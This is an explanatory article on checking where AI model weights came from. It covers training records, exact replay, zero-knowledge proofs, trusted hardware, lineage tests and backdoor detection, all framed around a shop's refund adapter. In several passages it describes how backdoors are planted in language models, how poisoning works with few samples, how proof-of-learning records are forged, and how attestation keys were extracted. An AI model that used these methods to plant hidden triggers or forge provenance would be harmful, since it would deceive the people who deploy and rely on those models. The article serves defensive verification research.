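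The score counts filled-in fields without checking whether their contents are true, so a false dataset name raises the score as much as a correct one. The score also partly reflects how well the program finds information. Two fields, for compliance with standards and the model's degree of autonomy, were empty in all 97,940 lists, which suggests that the program can't find these details even when a publisher provides them.

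Component lists are still useful when something goes wrong. If researchers find a backdoor in example-lab/base-8b, a company with hundreds of models can search its lists for that name to find the ones to examine first. The search will miss any model whose publisher left the base off the list. A list with digests would also show which version of the base each model came from.

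## Proving how weights were trained

Someone who doubts a quantized file can often repeat the quantization and compare digests. Repeating the training that produced the shop's adapter rarely works as a check, because a second run with the same data and settings usually ends with different weights. The adapter's author can still publish a record of the training. Researchers have tried to make such records checkable by replaying parts of the run, attaching mathematical proofs, or training inside hardware that signs a report of the code it loaded.

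### A build record for the adapter

Suppose the author rented a GPU, the kind of processor that trains most models, from a training platform. The author trained the adapter on 5,000 old support conversations, one per step, and saved a checkpoint (a copy of the adapter so far) every five steps. A record detailed enough to repeat the run might look like this:

```
subject:
  adapter_model.safetensors   sha256:b7e2...
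inputs:
  base model                  root digest 6a02...
  training data, in order     sha256:f19d...
  training code               commit 3c8e...
settings:
  adapter                     r = 16, α = 32
  optimizer, learning rate    AdamW, 0.0002
  random seed                 417
environment:
  hardware                    1 NVIDIA A100, 80 GB
  software                    container sha256:08ab...
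checkpoints:
  1,000 files                 root digest d55c...
author's statement:
  source of the data          own help desk, names removed
signer:                       the training platform
```

The software entry has to be exact. vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a guide to repeatable training runs, has the user uninstall one package and set several options, including one that fixes how GPUs combine their results. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) note in *Atlas* that developers have begun to use SLSA for fine-tuning.

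The platform's signature covers the whole record, but the platform is in a position to know only part of it:

| Field | What the platform can observe | What it takes on the author's word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, data and code | The digests of the files the job loaded | Where the conversations came from |
| Settings and seed | The values the author entered when starting the job | That the training code used those values |
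| Hardware and software | The GPU model and the container's digest | Anything the job downloaded later, unless the platform blocks network access |
| Checkpoints and adapter | The digests of the files the job wrote | That training produced those files |

The most serious gap is in the last row. A job could load the declared conversations, ignore them and write out weights that the author had prepared elsewhere. Every digest in the record would still be correct, much as TanStack's malicious packages had accurate build records. The platform can narrow the gap by running only a training program whose code is public, and by preventing the job from accessing the signing key. If the author trained at home instead, every field would be the author's unverified claim.

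### Why retraining gives different bytes

Rounding causes differences in training, as it does in quantization, because the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100 million therefore changes nothing:

```
(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000  =  0
(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1  =  1
```

A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of processing units and then combines their partial results. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains that different GPU models divide this work differently, and that memory delays can also change the order of the additions. Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so tiny differences grow.

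*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several causes of the problem besides rounding. Some processors treat extremely small numbers as zero, while others keep them. The same random seed gives different random numbers on an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple one. With ordinary data-loading software, changing the number of GPUs also changes the order of the training data.

Srivastava and colleagues trained the same model on three types of GPU, with the same software and seed, and got three different sets of weights. Such models can have similar overall accuracy but give different answers in individual cases, so two adapters made from the same recipe might treat the same borderline refund request differently. Nobody knows which differences between two sets of weights are safe to ignore, whereas someone comparing a rebuilt Python package with the original can safely ignore changes in formatting.

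### Training that repeats exactly

Engineers can remove these differences by forcing every operation into a fixed order. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish deterministic runs, which give the same bits each time on the same machine, from bitwise reproducible runs, which also give the same bits on other hardware. An outside checker usually needs bitwise reproducibility.

Large developers increasingly make training deterministic, mainly because it helps them find faults. *DASH* (2026) describes this as increasingly standard in industry, but reports that it can slow one part of training, the backward pass of attention, by up to 37.9%. Its scheduling method makes the deterministic version of that part up to 1.28 times faster. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model deterministic.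 In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues worked with ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, to trace faults in large training jobs by comparing runs bit by bit.

Reproducing a reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, also requires generating exactly the same text. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the first method for doing this reduced generation speed by about 61.5%. A later version cut the reduction to about 34%, and its developers extended the approach to fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

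OPEN-1B goes furthest. The company Gensyn trained this 1.6-billion-parameter language model from scratch on 48 GPUs in 29.5 days. Gensyn recorded a digest after every step and published all the training data and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Anyone can repeat a single step on one consumer computer, using an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple GPU or just a CPU, and should get exactly the published digest.

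Training this way was slower. On all 48 GPUs, OPEN-1B's software processed 217,500 tokens a second without computing digests, compared with 1,136,000 for a well-optimized standard program. With a digest at every step, as in the real run, it processed 169,400 tokens a second, 6.7 times slower than the standard program. Donaghy and colleagues' figure of about five times slower leaves out the time spent computing digests. Partly because of the slower speed, Gensyn trained on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, OLMo 2 1B, and OPEN-1B scores lower on standard tests.

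RepOps, the library that makes OPEN-1B's arithmetic repeatable, is proprietary. If it contained a hidden fault, the original run and every replay could share it, just as a compromised compiler can corrupt every rebuild that uses it.

### Checking a replay that is only close

Before exact replay was practical, researchers tried to tolerate small differences. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model. In their method, the trainer saves checkpoints and records which data came between them. A verifier takes one checkpoint, repeats the next segment of training and compares the result with the next checkpoint:

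```
accept if distance(replayed checkpoint, recorded checkpoint) < δ
```

The tolerance δ allows for rounding. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much work as training the model.

Zhang and colleagues soon disputed this in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021). Suppose a stolen model has a single weight, 10, and the tolerance is 0.05. The thief invents checkpoints at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 10, and alters the training data so that it barely moves the weight. A verifier who reruns the training step from 4.00 ends up at about 4.00. The next recorded checkpoint is 4.01, and the gap of about 0.01 is well within the tolerance, so the forgery passes.

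*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) found that this attack worked only when segments were long and the tolerance loose, and a verifier can require short segments. Fang and colleagues, who include the method's inventors, also found attacks that needed less computation and worked across settings. The original method saves effort by checking only the largest changes between checkpoints, and an attacker can control which changes those are. They concluded that nobody can make the method provably secure without a better theory of how noise affects training.

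The shop has a different question, because it already knows who published the adapter and wants to know whether the declared conversations produced it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, addressed this with a test based on memory. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, and it is usually lower for texts the model has just trained on:

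```
memorization = average loss on unseen texts − loss on this text
```

The memorization score for a declared conversation is the model's average loss on unseen texts minus its loss on that conversation, so losses of 3.0 and 2.6 give a score of 0.4. In experiments with GPT-2 and the Pythia models, the score was on average highest at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on a text. If the scores for one segment's texts do not rise at the first checkpoint after that segment, the trainer may have skipped them. The trainer also has to fix the random seed and data order in advance, so that they cannot search for a starting point that makes a false record fit.

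The verifier can test a small sample from every segment without retraining, and the checks can take as little as 1.3% of the original computation. But Choi and colleagues concede that checks using so little computation will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few examples. Donaghy and colleagues regard this as a serious weakness because a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

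### How many segments to replay

Replaying randomly chosen segments has a similar weakness. The adapter's run has 1,000 segments of five steps each. Suppose the author altered one segment and an auditor replays 100, chosen at random after the author has published the checkpoints' digests:

```
chance of catching it = 100 / 1,000 = 10%
```

The chance rises to about 65% if the author altered ten segments. To have a 95% chance of catching a single altered segment, the auditor has to replay 950 segments, which is almost as much work as repeating the whole run.

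An author who alters just one segment can do a lot of harm, for example by training a malicious adapter separately and inserting it as checkpoint 501. All the later segments would start from the malicious weights and replay perfectly. Looking for unusually large jumps between checkpoints might expose a crude substitution, but the author could spread the change over several segments. Sampling therefore works well against a trainer who skipped much of the work to save money, but it can easily miss a single deliberate change.

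OPEN-1B divides the checking among many volunteers, each of whom repeats a few training steps. An altered step can be caught only if a volunteer repeats it. If volunteers leave 90% of the steps unchecked, a single altered step has a 90% chance of going undetected, even if every check they made was exact.

For a small adapter, the shop could pay somebody to replay all 1,000 segments. That costs about as much as training the adapter again, which is cheap compared with training a base model. This works only if the run is exactly repeatable and the author is willing to hand over the conversations.

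### Settling disagreements between trainers

Exact replay also lets an auditor find where two runs diverged. Srivastava and colleagues used this for training services whose customers can't check the work themselves. The approach is called optimistic because the customer accepts the model unless an auditor challenges it.

The auditor's GPU may be a different type from the trainer's, so both sides calculate with extra precision and round the result after each layer of the model. The rounded results differ only when a value lies close to a rounding boundary. If the trainer's GPU calculates 2.4999 and the auditor's 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer records that it rounded down, and the auditor copies that choice. On GPT-2, this correction was necessary only about 20 times per training step.

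The trainer and the auditor each arrange the digests of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree. If the roots differ, they compare branches until they find the first checkpoint that differs, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge then has to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it. Srivastava and colleagues tested the method only on models with up to 117 million parameters, where it made training 1.2 to 1.4 times slower and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times slower.

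A dishonest trainer could lie about the rounding choices to select among slightly different honest results, but Srivastava and colleagues argue that this wouldn't be enough to insert a chosen backdoor.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reduces the judge's work further. The customer gives the same job to two or more trainers. If their answers differ, the judge finds the first step where they diverge, then the first operation within that step where they diverge, such as one multiplication of two matrices. The judge repeats only that operation to see who was wrong, so a customer with an ordinary computer can act as the judge.

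Verde guarantees the right answer if at least one trainer is honest. If all of them give the same false answer, nobody raises a dispute. The customer also has to pay for the job at least twice. Arun and colleagues measured a further overhead of about 60% for exact arithmetic with RepOps, using a billion-parameter model on a single GPU. OPEN-1B's much larger slowdown, measured against a faster standard program, suggests that 60% is optimistic for large runs.

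### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

All these checkers need the training data, which the author may be unable to share if it contains customers' conversations. A zero-knowledge proof lets the author show that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. The verifier doesn't rerun the training, so rounding differences between GPUs don't matter.

The prover first turns the training into equations over whole numbers. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe three methods that do most of the work:

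- A commitment is a short fingerprint of a large table of numbers, such as the weights or the training data. The prover can't change the table afterwards, but can reveal a requested value and prove that it matches the fingerprint.
- A sumcheck proves the total of a very long sum, such as those in matrix multiplication. The verifier sends random challenges, and each round halves the problem. A sum of about a million terms (2^20) takes 20 rounds.
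- A lookup handles operations that are awkward to write as equations. The prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table of correct answers.

A false calculation would have to satisfy challenges that the prover can't predict, so it has a negligible chance of passing. Systems differ a good deal in what they prove:

| System | What the proof covers | Model's parameters | Proving time |
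| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaizen (2024) | One training step on an image model | 10 million | 15 or 22 minutes, depending on the account |
| zkLoRA (2025) | One adapter step on one example | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 seconds for commitments |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (2025) | One adapter step | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds on two to four GPUs |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | The finished model's score on an auditor's test | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds |
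| zkLLMPoT (2026) | The same | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

Xia and colleagues warn against comparing the systems directly because they use different hardware, input lengths and security settings. Still, there has been striking progress since 2024. Kaizen needed many minutes to prove one step of training a small image model, whereas *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a step for models about a thousand times larger. Adapters make this easier because training changes only the small matrices added to a fixed base model.

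Proving a step still takes about a thousand times as long as performing it. At zkLoRA's speeds, the proofs for the shop's 5,000 steps would take one GPU 7 to 14 days. The commitments would add about 13 days for a model of 7 billion parameters. The training itself would take perhaps 10 to 20 minutes. Verifying each step takes less than four seconds.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) would cut the proving time to between one and two days at its reported speeds. Its method can combine the proofs of all the steps into one certificate that a verifier can check in under 200 milliseconds. The proof also covers rules about the data. For example, the shop could require that every conversation came from an approved collection, and the proof would fail if the author added one from elsewhere. With proving times this long, an author could justify a proof for an adapter that controls payments,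 but hardly for every adapter on a public hub. Training a large base model from scratch takes far more computation, so proving it remains impractical.

The commitment fixes which data the author used but doesn't show that the data was good. If the approved collection contained poisoned conversations, the proof would still be valid, and the shop couldn't inspect those conversations.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the trainer prove the finished model's score on test questions, which avoids the computation of proving each training step. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the questions, because a trainer who knew the questions in advance could prepare the model for them. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took, but the proof doesn't show which data or method produced the weights. The published times are for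 the main operations, measured separately, and not for a complete audit.

The shop has little use for such a proof because it has the adapter and base model and can run any test itself. The method is more useful when a model's owner keeps the weights secret. Even then, a good score doesn't rule out a backdoor that the auditor's questions never trigger.

### Training inside trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment costs much less than a mathematical proof. This is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the machine's own operator. The adapter's author could use one as follows:

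1. The processor loads the training program into protected memory, encrypts that memory and computes a digest of the program.
2. The program reads the base model and the conversations, computes their digests and trains the adapter.
3. The processor signs a report with an attestation key, a secret that only genuine chips should have. The report contains the program's digest, and the program can add the digests of its inputs and of the finished adapter.
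4. The shop checks that the key belongs to a genuine chip and that the digest is that of a training program it trusts.

This fills the gap in the platform's record. The report links the adapter to a program that reviewers have read, so the author can't substitute weights from elsewhere unless that program allows it. Nobody has to repeat the training run or see the conversations.

Atlas, from Intel's research laboratory, extends this from a single job to a model's whole history. Each training platform runs a small client that produces a signed record whenever a program prepares data, trains a model or tests one. A separate transparency service stores the records. Verifiers compare them with a list of expected stages to detect any that were skipped or done out of order. The format is partly based on C2PA, a standard for recording the origin of photographs and video.

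Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas on the fine-tuning of two fairly small models: BERT, an early language model, and a program that ranks search results. They also cite earlier work in which protected hardware slowed the fine-tuning of models such as Llama 2 by less than 10%, which is far smaller than a thousandfold increase. But the shop has to trust the chip maker, and Atlas explicitly does not cover physical attacks on the hardware.

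### Attacks that extracted the keys

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue showed how serious that exception is with TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between the processor and its memory to record the traffic. The equipment cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

The memory traffic is encrypted, but the same value in the same place always has the same encrypted form. An attacker who sees the same pattern repeatedly can build a dictionary that translates encrypted values back into the originals. The researchers used this to recover secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines that still passed the manufacturer's checks as trustworthy.

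With such a key, the adapter's author could train on an ordinary computer and sign a report that a protected processor had done the work, and the shop's check would pass. Nvidia's GPU protection relies on the processor's reports, so it was also affected. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers found that an attacker could run AI jobs with no protection.

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the company's technology is not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation for the same reason. Both companies had already excluded such attacks from what their hardware is meant to stop. But many customers want this hardware because they don't trust the machine's owner, who is the person best placed to attach such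 a device.

Reports from protected hardware still have some value because TEE.fail requires physical access. It doesn't help an intruder who breaks in over the internet or an author who rents a machine in a guarded data centre. But a valid report shows only that the signer had a genuine key. Srivastava and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that customers lose all protection if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU.

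The shop should therefore ask the data centre's operator for a second signature confirming that the chip is in its building. The shop then trusts the operator not to attack its own machines, much as it already trusts GitHub to run its build service honestly. A report from a computer in the author's own office is little more trustworthy than the author's word, because the author could attack that computer.

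TEE.fail doesn't affect mathematical proofs or exact replays, because neither depends on a secret inside a chip. An author could combine exact replay, the cheaper of the two, with protected hardware by publishing the hardware's report and the digest of every checkpoint from an exactly repeatable run. An author with a stolen key could forge the report but could not make an altered segment replay correctly. At least one independent auditor would need access to the conversations and would have to replay every segment.

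## What the weights themselves reveal about origin and hidden behaviour

A publisher may offer no training record, or one that a buyer has reason to doubt. Suppose a vendor offers the shop a complete customer-support model and claims to have trained it from scratch, but the shop suspects it is a fine-tune of example-lab/base-8b. The shop can look for evidence in the models themselves, because a fine-tune keeps many traces of its base. Statistical tests of lineage work well on models whose makers haven't tried to hide their origin. Tests for hidden behaviour are less dependable, and researchers have proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors can't be detected by any practical test.

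### Comparing two sets of weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each with its own row of numbers in the layer's weight matrices. Training starts from random numbers, and the order of the units doesn't affect what the model does, so there is no reason to expect two models trained from separate random starts to have similar units in the same positions. Fine-tuning changes the rows slightly but keeps them in the same positions.

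Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built a test on this. Their null hypothesis, the assumption they try to reject, is that the two models started from independent random weights. The test has five steps:

1. Take the same weight matrix from the same layer of both models.
2. Measure how similar each row in one matrix is to each row in the other, then pair up the rows so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
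3. Compute the rank correlation r between each row's position and its partner's position.
4. Convert r into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least that high if the null hypothesis is true.
5. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

With h rows, and d as the difference in position between a row and its partner, the correlation is:

```
r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (h × (h² − 1))
```

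For a toy layer with five rows, the results might be:

| Vendor's model | Positions of the partners of rows 1 to 5 | Sum of d² | r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tune of base-8b | 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Unrelated model | 4, 1, 5, 3, 2 | 24 | −0.2 |

A high correlation across five rows is weak evidence, because 5 of the 120 possible orders give a correlation of at least 0.9. But each layer of Llama 3.1-8B, for example, has 14,336 such rows, and a correlation that high across so many would almost never occur by chance.

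Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic handles at full precision. The tester can choose the false-alarm rate. If the shop acts only on p-values below 0.001, it will wrongly accuse about one in 1,000 unrelated vendors, even if they used the same training data as example-lab. The test also works after a lot of further training. It still linked Llemma, a mathematics model, to Llama 2 after training on 750 billion more tokens, over a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on.

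A dishonest vendor can defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units, which doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test. Each unit has weights in two matrices, and the vendor has to shuffle both in the same way to keep the model working. The second test uses each matrix separately to pair up the two models' units, then checks whether the two pairings agree. It still found the relationship when the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It also identified which layers Meta had kept when it cut Llama 3.1-8B down to make Llama 3.2-3B. Its false-alarm rate has no mathematical guarantee, although its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models looked like proper p-values.

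Neither version shows which of two related models came first, or whether both came from a third. Both also classify a distilled model, meaning one trained on another model's answers, as independent, because it starts from its own random weights. The shop cannot test its adapter alone this way either, because the adapter file contains no copy of the base model's rows.

### Comparing answers

The vendor may let the shop send prompts to the model without handing over the weights. For this case, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare the next token that each model produces:

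1. Choose a few thousand short random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to".
2. Send them to the vendor's model, the suspected base and several control models, which are comparable models that can't be the parent.
3. Calculate how often the vendor's model gives the same next token as each of the others.
4. Test one null hypothesis for each control: that the vendor's model agrees with the suspected base no more often than with that control.
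5. Report a match only after rejecting every one of these hypotheses. With ten controls, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05.

For example, the vendor's model might agree with base-8b on 50% of prompts and with the closest control on 40%. The test measures this gap in units of its expected random variation:

```
z = (0.50 − 0.40) / √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55 / number of prompts)

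   30 prompts:  z = 0.8   (could easily be chance)
3,000 prompts:  z = 7.8   (practically impossible by chance)
```

Nikolić and colleagues tested over 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Using 3,000 prompts, they found 80 to 90% of the true parent-child pairs, and 90 to 95% of the pairs they reported were correct. When they chose a candidate parent in advance, nearly all the reported pairs were correct.

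The 5% limit on false alarms covers only matches that arise by chance. Two unrelated models can also agree because their developers used similar data, and using more prompts makes these false matches more likely because it reveals weaker similarities. Accuracy also depends on the choice of controls. With only four random controls, the share of correct matches fell to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on a more varied set. A distilled model would probably also look like a relative, since its developer trained it to imitate the other model's answers. Nikolić and colleagues did not try to detect models that a vendor has deliberately disguised.

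*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trace that similar data alone can't produce. A model retains the texts it saw late in training slightly better than those it saw early. If example-lab shuffled its data at random, the later texts should be no more predictable to an unrelated model than the earlier ones. The null hypothesis is that the vendor's model is independent of example-lab's training run. The test statistic is the rank correlation between each text's position in that run and the probability the vendor's model assigns to it.

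The correlation is typically only between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear over enough texts. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tunes with 1 to 12 billion parameters, including some made by averaging several models' weights. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. In the three cases with the weakest evidence, fine-tuning had made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, so a vendor who escaped detection that way would be selling a worse model.

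| | Weights test | Answers test | Training-order test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the tester needs | Both sets of weights | Answers from the suspect, the base and controls | The base's training order and the suspect's answers |
| Result | All 69 related pairs found | 80–90% of pairs found, 90–95% of matches correct | p-value of 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six cases |
| Further training | Still works after 750 billion tokens | Heavy changes can hide the parent | Still works after 2.3 trillion tokens, with many more queries |

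Developers often keep their training data secret, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing only part of the training order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The test can also check published claims about training data. According to the documentation for pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use to study training, its developers removed duplicate texts from the data. The test gave strong evidence (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that they had actually trained it on the version with duplicates.

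Simpler fingerprints based on a model's answers take less work but are less certain. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares how often models give each possible one-token answer. When its two error rates are equal, the method rejects 7.3% of true identity claims and accepts 7.3% of false ones. It also placed an NVIDIA model closer to Alibaba's Qwen models than to its documented base, Llama, because NVIDIA had trained the base model so heavily.

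Conversation history can distort such checks. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, considers a reseller who answers the first messages with the model a customer paid for, then switches to a cheaper one. The cheaper model imitates the style of the earlier messages and so takes on the other model's fingerprint. Fingerprints also drift when no switch has taken place, and a standard test wrongly rejected all nine unswitched models that Tian tried. Tian instead has the genuine model continue the same conversation and compares the replies. This detected 81% of substitutions after four replies, with false alarms in 5.6% of cases where the model had not been switched.

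### Disputes over undisclosed base models

Companies have sometimes released a model without naming its base. In March 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor launched its Composer 2 model. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), users spotted references to Kimi and pressed Cursor for an explanation. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how it trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large dataset, mostly code, before reinforcement learning.

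A leftover name prompted Cursor to admit that it had built its model on an existing base, which settled the question of origin without a statistical test. Cursor employee Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from the base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) reports the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, which is a different quantity.

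Zhu and colleagues found strong statistical evidence that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was not trained independently of Llama 2-70B. When they compared the two models' weights, they again got a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. For an unrelated model of the same design, the p-value was 0.571.

Other accusations have relied on weaker numbers. In July 2025, an anonymous author reported a correlation of 0.927 between attention parameters in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-14B. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the author also found a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) reports that Huawei denied training its model from another company's. The notice is evidence that Huawei reused some code, but the weights could still have a different origin. The correlation is hard to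 interpret without knowing how high it usually is between unrelated models.

A Korean dispute shows how misleading such a number can be. In January 2026, KoreaTechDesk reported that the head of a rival company had accused the startup Upstage of deriving its Solar Open 100B model from a Chinese one, GLM-4.5-Air. The evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the models' LayerNorm parameters, which scale the signals passing through each layer. These parameters usually start at 1 and stay positive, so they look alike in almost any two models. Take three of them from each of two models:

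```
model A:  1.1   0.9   1.0
model B:  0.9   1.0   1.1

cosine similarity = 0.99
correlation       = −0.5
```

The two models' LayerNorm parameters have nearly perfect cosine similarity even though their values aren't correlated. The accuser later concluded in their repository, *solar vs glm*, that LayerNorm parameters alone can't show whether one model derives from another.

Upstage answered by presenting its training logs and checkpoints at a public session. They showed the model's errors starting high and gradually falling, as expected of a model trained from random weights. Without the logs, Upstage could only have argued about statistics. Korea's science ministry still planned another check, which was reasonable because a company can forge logs.

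### Searching adapters for backdoors

Knowing an adapter's base doesn't tell the shop whether the adapter has a backdoor, a hidden habit that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Several 2026 papers report ways to find one:

| Source and material examined | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*: patterns in adapter weights | All | None |
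| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*: size of the numbers in BA | All | None |
| *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*: summary of a fine-tune's weight changes | 40 of 47 | 0 of 80 |
| The same paper: summary of an adapter's weight changes | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| The same paper: comparison of outputs, for adapters | 41 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The perfect scores come from adapters the researchers made themselves. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) covers Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, but leaves attackers who adapt to the detector for future work. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tests its weight detector only on adapters for one small Qwen model. An attacker who knows a detector looks for unusually large numbers could try to train an adapter without them.

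*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of how the weights had changed. The method worked well for fine-tunes but missed every backdoored adapter. Comparing outputs caught 85% of the same adapters, so their backdoors did work. The adapters changed only the attention matrices, so one of the summary's tables, which covered a different part of the model, was empty. According to the paper, other summaries might still reveal backdoors in adapters.

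Even that rate would be hard to use on a public hub. If 100 of 100,000 adapters had backdoors, a detector with the same error rates would flag about 85 of those and about 2,080 clean ones, so only one alarm in 25 would be genuine. The shop has just one adapter and can investigate an alarm, but the adapter may still have a backdoor even if the detector doesn't flag it.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

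*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that detecting a backdoor can be impossible in principle. In its example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing the application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount.

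One of their constructions adds a digital signature check to any existing model:

```
if one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest:
    give the answer the attacker wants
otherwise:
    give the original model's answer
```

Only the attacker can produce valid signatures. As long as nobody can forge them, someone who can send inputs but not read the weights has no practical way to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, so no set of test questions will expose the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how an attacker can make the backdoor persist through further training.

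A reader of the weights might still notice the signature check, but another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and training data. The dishonest company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the initial random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honest one, as long as certain mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in a lattice, are hard to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer. The proof doesn't cover large language models trained in the usual way, so it doesn't show that the shop's adapter could hide a backdoor this well.

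The theorem shows that a proof of training has to cover how the starting numbers were chosen. If the adapter's author can choose them freely, even a perfect proof that the training followed the agreed program doesn't rule out a backdoor. The shop could supply the random seed, the author could prove that the numbers were chosen fairly, or several independent parties could generate them together.

An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such an attacker can't plant a trigger rule that is cryptographically hard to reconstruct. If training on poisoned examples teaches the model the rule, anyone with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn it too. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the proof.

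This helps a defender who has already collected inputs that trigger the backdoor. The shop has none, and Kaneko's result doesn't provide a way to find the first one. The result also excludes an attacker who writes the backdoor directly into the weights, which the publisher of an adapter can do.

### Accurate records of poisoned training

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison a model at every size. Many people had assumed an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. If each document had 1,000 tokens, 250 of them would make up about one millionth of the largest dataset. Souly and colleagues found the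 same pattern in fine-tuning.

A developer could unknowingly train on these documents and still publish a complete and honest record. Nobody could have read all the data first. One person reading 300 tokens a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need over 7,000 years to read 260 billion tokens.

A person could read the adapter's 5,000 conversations, at 400 tokens each, in about three weeks. But the poison might be 100 conversations in which a customer mentions a "loyalty review" and receives a refund. Each would look like an ordinary case of a generous employee. The reader would have to notice the pattern across them, then guess that the adapter had learned to approve any request containing those words.

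Nobody can determine a model's behaviour from its training data and settings, so someone still has to test the finished model, and the tests may miss the input that triggers a hidden behaviour.

### Tracing and recalling affected models

Like a list of components, a training record is most useful once somebody has found a problem. Suppose researchers discover that a dataset used to train base-8b contained poisoned documents. Developers may since have fine-tuned, merged and quantized the model many times under new names. If each version has a record that lists the digests of its inputs, a hub or a large company can find them all:

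```
affected = {digest of the poisoned dataset}

repeat until nothing new turns up:
    add every model whose record lists an affected digest as an input
```

The first pass finds base-8b, the next finds its direct fine-tunes and adapters, and later passes find the merged and quantized copies. The hub can then warn users or block the listed digests. The shop would learn that its adapter depends on an affected base, even though nobody had tampered with the adapter itself. It could then return to an older model or remove the agent's permission to issue refunds before the next customer conversation.

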